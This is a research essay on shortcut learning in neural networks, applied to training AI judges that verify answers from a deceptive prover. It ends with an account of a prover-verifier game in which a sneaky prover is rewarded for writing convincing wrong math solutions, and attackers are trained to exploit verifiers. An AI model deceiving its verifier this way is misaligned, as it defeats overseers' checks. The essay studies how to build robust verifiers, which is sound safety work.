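A feature can be easy to use because it is amplified or because the rule for reading it is simple. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary that gets the best accuracy from a feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, with one class on each side. In their 5-slab feature, the two classes alternate in five bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

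The researchers built 50-dimensional datasets with one linear feature and many 5-slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. After training, they tested whether the networks used a feature by shuffling its values across examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the slab features together changed neither accuracy nor confidence. One network relied on a single linear feature and not on any of 249 slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned the slabs and reached 100 percent accuracy, so the earlier networks had not lacked the capacity or data to learn them.

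The networks relied on the linear feature even when it was less predictive than the other features. In another dataset, the linear feature alone allowed at most 95 percent accuracy, while any one of many 7-slab features allowed 100 percent. Even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay, the networks scored only 94 to 95 percent on new examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced their accuracy to 49.8 percent.

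Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. In $d$ dimensions, training gives the linear feature a weight roughly $\sqrt d$ times that of a three-band feature, whose weight hardly changes from its starting value. Their image test joined a handwritten 0 to a picture of a car, or a 1 to a picture of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to classify these images by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the vehicles with 95.4 percent accuracy when the digits were absent.

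A greeting resembles the linear feature because its presence moves the score one way, whatever else the answer contains. Whether 126 is the right total for the library books depends on the question, so it can't be judged from any single word of the answer. The correctness of the sum therefore looks like a complex feature, but the definition by linear pieces doesn't obviously extend to arithmetic. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because no general, rigorous definition of a feature existed.

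### Gradient starvation in networks

The term gradient starvation comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In the paper's simplified setting, every example of a class contains one feature, and only a fraction also contain a second. The network soon fits all the examples using the frequent feature, so it learns the rarer one slowly.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, generalised the idea from frequency to strength. They also work in the wide-network regime, where the network is a fixed matrix multiplied by its parameters. They take that matrix, with each row's sign flipped to match its label, and split it into perpendicular directions. Each direction counts as a feature, and its singular value $s_j$, which measures how much of the matrix lies along it, is the feature's strength. Let $z_j^*$ be the trained network's response to feature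 $j$. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

Strengthening feature 1 weakens the network's response to feature 2. They prove this for two classes and two features, under cross-entropy with weight decay, whenever feature 1 is stronger and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that they occur in some of the same examples. Hermann and colleagues point out that this notion of strength mixes predictivity with availability, since a feature can have a large singular value for either reason.

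Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units on two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the crescents overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the researchers moved the groups apart just enough for a straight line to separate them, the network used the horizontal axis and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a change of optimiser didn't restore the curved boundary.

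Their test with coloured digits is harder to interpret. A network had to sort digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and the colour matched the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1 percent accuracy on the training data and 23.7 percent on the test, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0 percent. But the dataset has 25 percent label noise, so the shape of the digit could give at most 75 percent accuracy. Colour was the better predictor in training, and a network could favour it for that reason alone. The results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, don't have this problem, because hair colour itself is the label. Only 0.85 percent of the training faces were blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.6 percent on average but only 40.4 percent in the worst group.

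Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate this with a chess book that marks the best move in every diagram with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can reach zero loss either by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. They object only that once the network has learned the arrows, no error remains from which it could learn chess. They add that starvation can help if the dominant feature also holds in the test data, because ignoring the weaker features protects the network from fitting noise. This would apply to a judge facing a deceiver that never changes.

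### When a perfect content feature still loses

A judge may rely on the tell even when its content feature is always right and the tell is not. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can happen even in a linear model.

In their data, the first coordinate is a shortcut that matches the label 90 percent of the time and has a size of 10. The second is a stable feature that always matches the label and has a size of 1. Another 298 coordinates are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10 percent of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. After 50,000 passes through the data, its test accuracy was below 40 percent.

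The explanation is that cross-entropy keeps changing the weights after the model has classified every training example correctly. The margin of an example is $y$ times the score, which is positive when the verdict is right. The loss shrinks as margins grow but never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing. In the long run, their direction approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the lowest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

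Some invented numbers show why this favours the shortcut. Suppose there are 2,000 examples, each with 1,000 noise coordinates, and the shortcut fails in five of them. A model that uses only the stable feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum of squared weights is 1. A weight of 0.2 on the shortcut gives 1,995 examples a margin of 2 and the five exceptions a margin of −2. The model can then use the noise to raise the exceptions' margins. Each exception has its own random noise pattern, so small weights that match the five patterns can add about 3.5 to their margins while moving the other examples' margins by only about 0.25 either way. All the margins are now above 1. The squared weights sum to 0.04 for the shortcut and about 0.06 for the noise, which together is about a tenth of the sum for the stable feature.

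The model has memorised the exceptions in its training data, which doesn't help it with new ones. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, accuracy on new examples was about 90 percent where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 percent where it didn't. They also prove that, with high probability, the max-margin solution gives the shortcut a larger contribution than the stable feature. The theorem requires that exceptions make up less than a tenth of the examples, that the shortcut is large enough, and that there are enough noise coordinates relative to the number of exceptions. It can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

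This doesn't contradict the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear networks are nearly unbiased. Their data had no noise coordinates that a network could use to memorise exceptions, and neither feature predicted the label perfectly. In both their setup and the two-weight judge, no set of weights fits every example, so the loss has a definite minimum and the weights settle there.

### Three explanations compared

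The explanations overlap, and Pezeshki and colleagues treat simplicity bias and gradient starvation as closely related. The explanations differ on why the judge relies on the tell, and especially on what happens to the examples where the tell fails.

| Explanation | Why the model relies on the tell | Loss used in the proof | Role of the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity bias | The tell needs a simpler decision boundary | Hinge loss | None in the proof, where every informative feature is perfect |
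| Gradient starvation | Examples that the tell fits stop pulling on the weights | Cross-entropy with weight decay | They keep pulling, so a tell with many exceptions starves other features less |
| Margin | The tell plus memorised noise needs smaller weights | Cross-entropy on separable data | The model fits them through noise, without the content feature |

Shah and Puli seem to disagree about whether seeking a large margin leads to shortcuts. Shah and colleagues argue that a classifier with the largest margin would use all the features, but trained networks ignore most of them. Puli and colleagues argue that networks learn the shortcut because training seeks a large margin. They differ partly because of their data. Shah's features are similar in size, so using more of them increases the margin, whereas Puli's shortcut is ten times the size of the stable feature. Work by Pezeshki and colleagues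 also helps explain the difference. Training a deep network enlarges the margin in its internal representation, and that margin can be large even when the boundary runs close to the original inputs.

One detail in Shah's results also fits the margin explanation. On the dataset where the linear feature could give only 95 percent accuracy, the networks scored 98 to nearly 100 percent on their training examples and about 95 percent on new ones. They had fitted most of the exceptions without learning the slab features, probably by memorising those examples.

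More training should help a judge overcome gradient starvation as long as the deceiver's tell has exceptions, because training on those exceptions keeps moving the judge towards the content feature. It would not help a judge that can memorise the exceptions.

### The optimiser also matters

The pull towards simple or strong features can help, as it did in a digit-reading experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026). The experiment compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes each step on a small random batch of examples, with two other optimisers. Adam, long the default for deep networks, adjusts the step size for each parameter. Muon, a newer method that DeepSeek used to train its V4 model, evens out each update so that the weights move equally far in strong and weak directions.

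Their theory concerns linear networks with two layers. Under gradient descent, the learned size $\sigma$ of a component whose final strength is $s$ follows

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sigma(s-\sigma)$$

Under gradient descent, a component of strength $s$ grows slowly at first and then rapidly, and the time it takes is proportional to $1/s$, so the network learns the strongest component first. Under a simplified Muon, every component grows as $t^2$ until it reaches its final size, so the weakest finishes first because its final size is the smallest.

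The researchers added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a different position for each of the ten digits. The digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly. A small image network trained with SGD relied on the digit for much longer than one trained with Muon. When the researchers moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the SGD network mostly followed the digit and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD. But when the researchers made the pixel brighter, SGD did worse than Muon. The pattern was the same when only 90 or 95 percent of the images had the pixel.

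SGD's preference for one feature at a time therefore helps a judge when the true feature is stronger than the tell, and hurts it when the tell is stronger. Even a small tell can be strong. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, changed one pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used a fixed position and colour for each class, chosen to stand out most consistently from the original images. Training ResNet-18 on the altered images cut its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 94.01 to 15.56 percent. They trained the network with SGD, which had favoured the digit over a moderately bright pixel in the earlier experiment. But their photographs were harder to classify than handwritten digits, and their pixel was selected to be conspicuous.

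Dragutinović and colleagues describe all their experiments as small, and one of their results depended heavily on details of the setup. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on cyclic number sequences with different step sizes. With SGD, it could continue a sequence with a step size it had never seen, but with Muon it couldn't. SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added the usual feed-forward layers, and typical language models have all three. They also note that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so SGD is an unlikely choice for a large judge even though it did best in the digit test.

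### From images to a pretrained judge

None of these results comes from a judge. The proofs concern linear models, very wide networks or networks with one hidden layer, and the experiments mostly use synthetic points and images. However, Puli and colleagues found that loss functions designed to even out the margins reduced shortcut learning on language tasks as well as images, so their explanation has some support for text. Many of the networks also started from random weights, whereas a language-model judge is pretrained on a large amount of text before it is trained on any labels.

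Pretraining could change which feature is easier to learn. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive features a linear classifier could more easily read from the untrained network. For a judge, the relevant starting point is the pretrained representation. If wrong sums are as clear in that representation as greetings are, the greeting has no initial advantage. A developer can check this before training by freezing the model and fitting two linear classifiers to its representations, one to predict the author and one to predict correctness. The size of each signal matters as well as the classifier's accuracy, because a faint signal can be perfectly readable but still produce a small gradient.

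Pretraining doesn't guarantee protection against shortcuts, at least in images. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the altered photographs after it had learned to classify the unaltered ones, and it still switched to the pixel. Hermann and colleagues found that backgrounds also influenced networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first result is more worrying for judges because the network had already learned the task that the shortcut displaced.

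Each explanation applies to a trained judge only under certain conditions. The wide-network results apply only if fine-tuning changes the judge's internal features little, so that the strengths measured at the start still describe it later. Strong starvation requires a tell with few exceptions, which can occur when the sneaky role always gives wrong answers. The margin explanation requires that the judge train until it fits nearly every example, and that the examples contain enough irrelevant detail for it to memorise the exceptions. Long written solutions contain plenty of such detail, but a judge that sees each answer only once has less opportunity to memorise it.

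A developer could tell these cases apart by saving copies of the judge during training and testing each on counterexamples from the training data and on counterexamples it has never seen. If the judge is learning the content feature late, accuracy should rise on both sets. If it is memorising exceptions, accuracy should rise on the training set but stay low on the unseen one.

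## How much evidence it takes before checking content pays

Training a judge longer on the same answers gives it no new evidence that a tell is unreliable, but training it on more answers can. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how many answers a judge needs before it starts checking content.

The theory treats learning as compression. In its basic setup, a sender and a receiver both have a set of answers, but only the sender knows which are correct. If correct and wrong answers are equally common, labeling them for the receiver takes one bit per answer. The sender can instead send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by any corrections the rule needs. This message is shorter if the rule saves more bits on the labels than it takes to describe the rule. According to the theory, a trained network behaves as if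 it had chosen the rule that makes the whole message shortest.

For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected length of the message is

$$J(p) = L(p) + N\,b(p), \qquad b(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and $b(p)$ is the average number of bits per label once the receiver has the rule, which is the cross-entropy loss with logarithms to base 2. The sender transmits the rule once but encodes a label for every example, so short rules minimize the total number of bits when there are few examples, and accurate rules do when there are many.

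Let $L_t$ and $b_t$ be the costs of a tell, and $L_c$ and $b_c$ the costs of a content rule. The two messages are equally long when $L_t + N b_t = L_c + N b_c$, which gives

$$N^* = \frac{L_c - L_t}{b_t - b_c}$$

The number of examples needed is the extra bits for the complex rule divided by the bits it saves per example.

### A judge with a 20,000-bit content rule

Suppose a perfect content rule takes 20,000 more bits to describe than a tell, an invented figure. If the tell is right 75 percent of the time, encoding a label takes 0.415 bits when the tell is right and 2 bits when it is wrong, or 0.811 bits on average. With the content rule, encoding the labels takes no additional bits. The judge should therefore switch to the content rule after 20,000 / 0.811, or about 25,000, examples.

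| Tell's predictivity | Bits per label | Examples needed | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | 25,000 | 6,200 |
| 93.2% | 0.358 | 56,000 | 3,800 |
| 99.9% | 0.0114 | 1.75 million | 1,750 |
| 100% | 0 | no number suffices | none exist |

The second row shows the style judge from the earlier example with two roles. In the last row, the content rule saves nothing on any label, so the tell gives the shorter message however large the training set is.

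A better tell takes fewer counterexamples to dislodge, because each one is more surprising and so takes more bits to encode. A good tell is still hard to dislodge because its counterexamples are rare. A training set of 100,000 answers with a 99.9 percent tell contains only about 100. If a developer raised that to about 3,100 while keeping the set the same size, the content rule would already be worth learning.

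Real content checks make mistakes, which changes the result considerably. Encoding each label takes 0.610 bits with the 85 percent check from the earlier example, more than with the 93.2 percent tell, so no amount of data makes the judge replace the tell with the check. The judge could still use both, which would take 0.251 bits per label, 0.107 fewer than the tell alone. If the check takes 20,000 bits to describe, adding it would reduce the total number of bits after about 186,000 examples. Even then, as in the earlier example, only the judge's confidence would change.

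### Measuring the cost of a rule

The shortest possible description of a rule is a theoretical quantity that nobody can compute in general. Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns the rule, a method called prequential coding. They train a network on the first examples, measure its loss on the next ones, add those to the training set and repeat. The description length is roughly the total loss in excess of what the final network would have had:

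$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

where $p_i$ is the network trained on the examples before number $i$. A judge that guessed on 20,000 balanced examples and then suddenly mastered the content rule would have a description length of 20,000 bits.

By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. The researchers measure how many examples it takes to learn each feature separately, with the other features shuffled, and then predict what happens when the features compete. This separate measurement keeps the reasoning from being circular, even though the theory is also meant to predict how much data a network needs.

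A judge needs more data before checking content becomes worthwhile if it can use a tell instead. In the example, the content rule would become worthwhile after 20,000 examples without a tell, but a 93.2 percent tell raises that to 56,000. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for two-layer networks. In an XOR task, the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input alone helps predict it. When a simple linear shortcut is present, a number of examples that would otherwise be enough to learn this rule is no longer enough.

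The description-length account doesn't explain whether or how gradient descent finds the shortest message. For example, Puli and colleagues' linear model kept relying on its shortcut by memorising the exceptions. More data should make that harder, because a larger training set contains more exceptions to memorise.

### When more data makes the judge worse

Marty and colleagues also derive a second threshold, beyond which additional data moves the network away from the robust rule. It arises when the training data come from several environments, $e$, in which the same surface feature relates to the label in different ways. A rule can then work out the environment first and apply whatever relationship holds there:

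$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{e} p(y \mid x, e)\,p(e \mid x)$$

This is the best possible predictor on data from those environments, but it can fail in a new one. It takes more bits to describe than the robust rule, so it needs the fewest bits overall only when there are enough examples.

Each deceiver could be an environment for a judge, though this is an inference because the experiments did not involve judges. Suppose one deceiver's wrong answers are longer than its correct ones, while another's are shorter. Length alone then doesn't predict which answers are wrong across the two, but with enough data, a judge may learn to recognise each deceiver and apply a separate rule about length to each.

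As an invented example, suppose the content check is right 85 percent of the time and takes 20,000 bits. The judge could instead use a separate rule for each deceiver, which would always be right in training but would take 70,000 bits. The content check starts to save bits overall after about 51,000 examples. After about 82,000, the separate rules use fewer bits in total, because they also predict the labels that the check gets wrong. Between those two numbers, the judge relies on content. If content checking were perfect, the separate rules would never save bits, so there would be no upper limit.

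Training may also favour recognising the deceivers over checking the content, however large the training set is. This happens if recognising them takes fewer bits and predicts the labels at least as well. It is a realistic worry, because Sun and colleagues' classifier told language models apart easily. Adding deceivers should help, since the judge then has to learn to recognise more authors.

### The test with coloured digits

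Marty and colleagues tested both thresholds with coloured digits, using the same task as Pezeshki and colleagues, which was to sort 0–4 from 5–9. Shape was the robust feature and colour was the simple shortcut. In some experiments, the rightmost column of pixels also held a watermark, a random pattern that a network could use to identify the environment if it had memorised which patterns belonged to each environment.

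In the first experiment, the shape always indicated the right label, and the colour did so 75 percent of the time. Networks relied on the colour when trained on few images and on the shape when trained on more.

In the second, the researchers flipped 15 percent of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 85 percent of the time. There were two equally common environments, each with 50 watermarks. Red meant a high label in one environment and a low label in the other, so colour alone was useless, but colour and watermark together predicted every label, including the flipped ones. The networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data, and with more data they came to rely on the watermarks instead.

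The researchers used a shuffling test like that of Shah and colleagues to find where a network switched. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switch points correlated at 0.976. Networks stopped relying on the colour sooner when it was noisier, and moved away from shape later when the bank of watermarks was larger.

The networks shifted gradually from relying on tells to checking content. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because each of its candidate rules uses a separate set of features, but a real network can combine a partly learned content check with whatever is still useful in a tell. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and started from random weights. Measuring description length requires training a new network for each of many dataset sizes, which would take a lot of compute for a large judge.

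### Which feature a fine-tuned language model uses

Experiments on pretrained language models support the same trade-off between how hard a feature is to extract and how much evidence favors using it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a puzzle about BERT. After fine-tuning on an inference dataset, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences share all their words. Yet a classifier could recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations more than 90 percent of the time. The training data also contained evidence for using that information, since about 10 percent of the examples with such overlap were counterexamples.

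Their explanation is that one feature can be harder to extract than another even if a classifier can eventually read both. They measured extractability, which is closely related to availability, in bits, using the same kind of prequential coding that Marty and colleagues later used. The measure reflects both how much data the classifier needs and how accurate it becomes.

They first trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The tell was the presence of the number 2, and the true feature varied between experiments. When the true feature was the presence of the number 1, which took about 290 bits to extract, the network learned to rely on it even when only 0.1 percent of the examples contradicted the tell. When the true feature was that the first and last numbers matched, which took about 398,000 bits to extract, the network failed to learn it even when a large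 share of the examples contradicted the tell. Encoding all 200,000 labels directly would take only 200,000 bits, so on the description-length account the training set was too small for learning the rule to save bits.

The researchers then fine-tuned language models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They built 20 datasets, each pairing a grammatical rule with a tell such as sentence length, verb tense or the presence of certain words. They started with 2,000 examples in which the rule and the tell agreed, then varied the share of counterexamples from zero to 50 percent. For each dataset, they recorded the smallest share at which the model learned the rule almost perfectly.

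The easier the rule was to extract relative to the tell, the fewer counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, but only −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the tell, T5 learned it without counterexamples. The researchers note that they did not establish whether extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first using other training to make a feature easier to extract.

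The training sets contained only one kind of counterexample, which for a judge trained to detect wrong answers would correspond to correct answers in the deceiver's style. They never included the equivalent of wrong answers in the honest side's style, which a judge faces when a new deceiver writes differently.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) also tested this second case in a follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews, using a reward model that rewarded positive text when the prompt contained a target feature and negative text when it didn't. In one task, the target was a rating above six out of ten, and the tell was the word "review" before the rating.

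GPT-2 again needed more counterexamples when the target was harder to extract. To get high reward on prompts with only the tell, it needed counterexamples to make up 1 percent of the training data for one target, 5 percent for another and 50 percent for the hardest. On prompts with only the target, more counterexamples clearly helped in the rating task but gave mixed results elsewhere. The model could therefore stop relying on the tell without learning to use the target instead. A judge trained only on correct answers in the deceiver's style might likewise stop rejecting answers in that style but still accept errors in a new one. These experiments used early language models and one tell at a time, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to current judges.

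### How pretraining changes the price

Description length depends on what a network has already learned, so pretraining can shorten the description of a content rule, as Marty and colleagues suggest. If pretraining cut the rule's extra length in the example from 20,000 bits to 2,000, the judge would abandon the 93.2-percent-accurate tell after about 5,600 examples instead of 56,000.

Two theoretical papers support the general idea. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) shows that fine-tuning needs fewer examples when the pretrained weights already mark out the relevant features. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) proves, in a framework based on common fine-tuning methods, that better pretrained models need fewer examples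 to learn a new task. But pretraining can also reduce the number of examples needed to learn to recognise authors, so for a judge it could lower the second threshold along with the first.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, measured the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on between one million and one billion words, and compared them with the original, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label perfectly. In one task, the model could go by whether the main verb ended in "ing" or by whether the sentence contained the word "the". They then tested each model on sentences in which the two features disagreed, to see which one it had learned.

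| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which models began to favour the linguistic feature |
|---|---|
| 1 million | above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | mixed results with none |

Even models with little pretraining learned most of the linguistic features when the surface feature was uninformative, but they needed far more pretraining text before they favored linguistic features over surface ones. Among the surface features, the models showed little bias toward sentence length but a strong bias toward title case.

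*Think Twice* (2023) reports a similar trend in question answering. Models with more pretraining data and more parameters generally relied less on shortcuts after fine-tuning, although RoBERTa-Large was an exception for one shortcut.

Current language models train on far more text than RoBERTa did, which should make them more likely to rely on content. But whether an answer is true is much harder to detect than the form of a verb, and Warstadt and colleagues expect features that depend on world knowledge to need more pretraining.

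### When a model's representations make truth easy to read

A pretrained judge learns a content rule more easily when its internal representations readily separate true from false. Researchers study this separation with probes, small classifiers trained on the representations of a frozen model. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example of one class above a random example of the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

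There is good evidence that probes can tell true statements from false ones when the facts are simple. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. On statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probes were almost perfect from the early layers onwards. Such probes also seem to use more than wording, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that classifiers given only a statement's wording did little better than chance on most of the datasets researchers use for this purpose.

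The depth of the layer matters, though. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe that Poulis and colleagues had trained on positive statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The early layers apparently tracked a mixture of truth and sentence form, and the problem disappeared in the middle layers. Even probes that do very well on one kind of statement can fail on a closely related kind. *How High Is 0.6?* re-examined published probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another. On statements that one number is smaller than another, their accuracy was 7 percent for a 13-billion-parameter model and 55 percent for a 70-billion-parameter one.

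Truth is harder to read from a model's representations when checking it takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues' tests included equations with one, two or three operations and statements about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. Truth became readable only in later layers, and a probe trained on one task transferred poorly to tasks that took a few more steps. They conclude that linear truth directions are reliable mainly for factual recall and break down when the model has to compute and store intermediate results. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that predicting a model's mathematical errors from its representations was substantially harder than detecting harmful content.

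*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers planted errors in worked arithmetic problems, such as a result that was off by one, ten times too large or in the wrong unit. Linear probes on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters separated faulty contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. The researchers also report that the signal carried over to types of error left out of the probe's training.

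The difference may come from how much the model has to compute. In Goel and colleagues' problems, the earlier steps are written out, so the model can check a step against numbers already in the text, but Poulis and colleagues' equations require it to work out the intermediate results internally. Neither study tested this explanation, so it is a guess. If it is right, checking content should be easier when provers show their work. Showing the work would not necessarily help with the sneaky answer to the library problem, which contained no false step.

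A model won't necessarily act on an error that a probe can detect in its representations. In the same experiments, the probe that detected planted errors was near chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. When the researchers asked the models for their confidence, the answers fell into two extreme values with indistinguishable error rates. A model prompted to judge, without fine-tuning, might therefore fail to use an error signal that its representations contain. Fine-tuning could teach it to use that signal, and the high probe scores suggest that this wouldn't take many examples. Instructions can also help. Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model to assess correctness could improve how well probes transferred between factual tasks.

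Unfamiliar wording makes true statements harder to tell from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered simple true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation. Probes of Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 0.96 on the original statements. The scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, even though the researchers retrained the probes on the altered statements. They fell about as steeply on questions that the model normally answered correctly. Larger models were not reliably more robust. With one type of probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust model tested, although robustness increased slightly with size when the researchers asked models directly whether a statement was true.

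A deceiver's style can therefore affect how hard it is for a judge to check the content, as well as helping the judge recognise who wrote it. An unusual style may make errors harder to spot and authorship easier to recognise. Nobody has measured these two effects together in a trained judge.

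## What happened when provers and verifiers were trained against each other

The most direct evidence on whether judges learn to recognize a deceiver's habits comes from the prover-verifier game that Kirchner and colleagues ran at OpenAI. They measured how easily a small classifier could tell the helpful and sneaky provers apart as training went on. They also compared two ways of rewarding the provers, and only one made the verifier steadily harder to fool.

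### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues added about 100,000 synthetic problems to their school mathematics set so that a shortage of data wouldn't limit training, and gave half the problems to the verifier and half to the prover. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but in the main run the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

One language model plays both provers. After each retraining of the verifier, the prover trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the assigned role. Both models restart from their initial weights each round. Only the verifier's training mixture changes between rounds, so any gain or loss in the verifier's performance must come from the solutions it trained on.

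That mixture contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions overall, but not within each prover role. From the second round on, a habit that distinguishes the roles therefore also predicts whether a solution is correct.

### Two ways to reward the provers

The first reward, signed relative convincingness (SRC), puts convincing the verifier first. The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Let $V$ be the verifier's score for a solution and $V'$ that score minus the batch average. Let $a$ be +1 if the solution suits the role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −1 if it doesn't. Then

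$$R_{\text{SRC}} = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second, correctness-gated convincingness (CGC), puts the role first:

$$R_{\text{CGC}} = \begin{cases} V & \text{if } a = +1 \\ -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value −2 is lower than practically any score the verifier gives. The difference between the two rewards is clearest for the sneaky prover. Suppose it writes four solutions with the following invented scores, which average zero:

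| Sneaky prover's solution | Verifier's score | SRC reward | CGC reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong but convincing | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Obviously wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Under SRC, an obviously wrong solution earns no more than a correct one, so the sneaky prover gains only by finding errors that the verifier misses. Under CGC, any wrong solution earns more than any correct one, so the prover can raise its reward fastest by first getting answers wrong, however crudely, and learning to be convincing later. Kirchner and colleagues observed roughly this pattern under CGC, where the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly but its solutions became convincing more slowly than under SRC.

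### How easily a small classifier told the roles apart

To measure separability, the researchers saved a copy of the prover every 400 training steps. For each copy, they trained a new, very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones, using a small balanced set of both.

Under SRC, the classifier could almost always recognise the role by the end of the first round, with an AUC close to 1. In the last round, its AUC stayed close to 0.5, or chance, throughout. Under CGC, the classifier could easily tell the two roles apart throughout training.

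A classifier could also get a high AUC by spotting the errors in sneaky solutions, without reading a tell. The last SRC round suggests that such a small classifier can't spot subtle errors, because it was near chance even though the sneaky prover's task was to write wrong solutions. But many early sneaky solutions had obvious flaws. One from the first round adds 45 and 90 to get 110. Another, from early in the second, answers a question about glasses of lemonade by discussing the meaning of the word "lemonade" and pressure from the seller's relatives. A classifier can recognise such rambling without checking any sums, but the rambling is also a fair sign that the answer is wrong. Some of the early separability may therefore come from features related to whether the solution is correct.

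The low AUC in the last round may also partly reflect how often the sneaky prover was correct. In later rounds, it needed more training steps before fewer than 10 percent of its solutions were correct. Until then, many of its solutions were correct, so the two roles were harder to tell apart. This could explain a low AUC early in a round better than one at the end. Comparing copies of the prover that are wrong equally often would control for this.

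### How robust the verifiers became

Separability and robustness moved in opposite directions. Under SRC, the sneaky prover took longer each round to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. Under CGC, with a verifier of the same size, this time fell from round 1 to round 3 and did not begin to rise until round 5 (rounds are numbered from 0).

The two provers share weights, so training the helpful one could slow the sneaky one's progress. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers that were only sneaky, against verifiers from five rounds of SRC training. One kind of attacker received the SRC reward, another the CGC reward, and a third the verifier's score. The first two succeeded once 95 percent of their solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third succeeded once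 its accuracy fell below 20 percent.

Later verifiers generally took longer to exploit, and larger ones were harder to exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against any version from after the first round. When it had a thousandth, the SRC attackers and those rewarded for the score alone could still find exploits until round 4. A verifier that recognised only its old opponent's habits should do badly against a new one, but these attackers may have had many of the same habits because they started from the same kind of model and pursued similar rewards.

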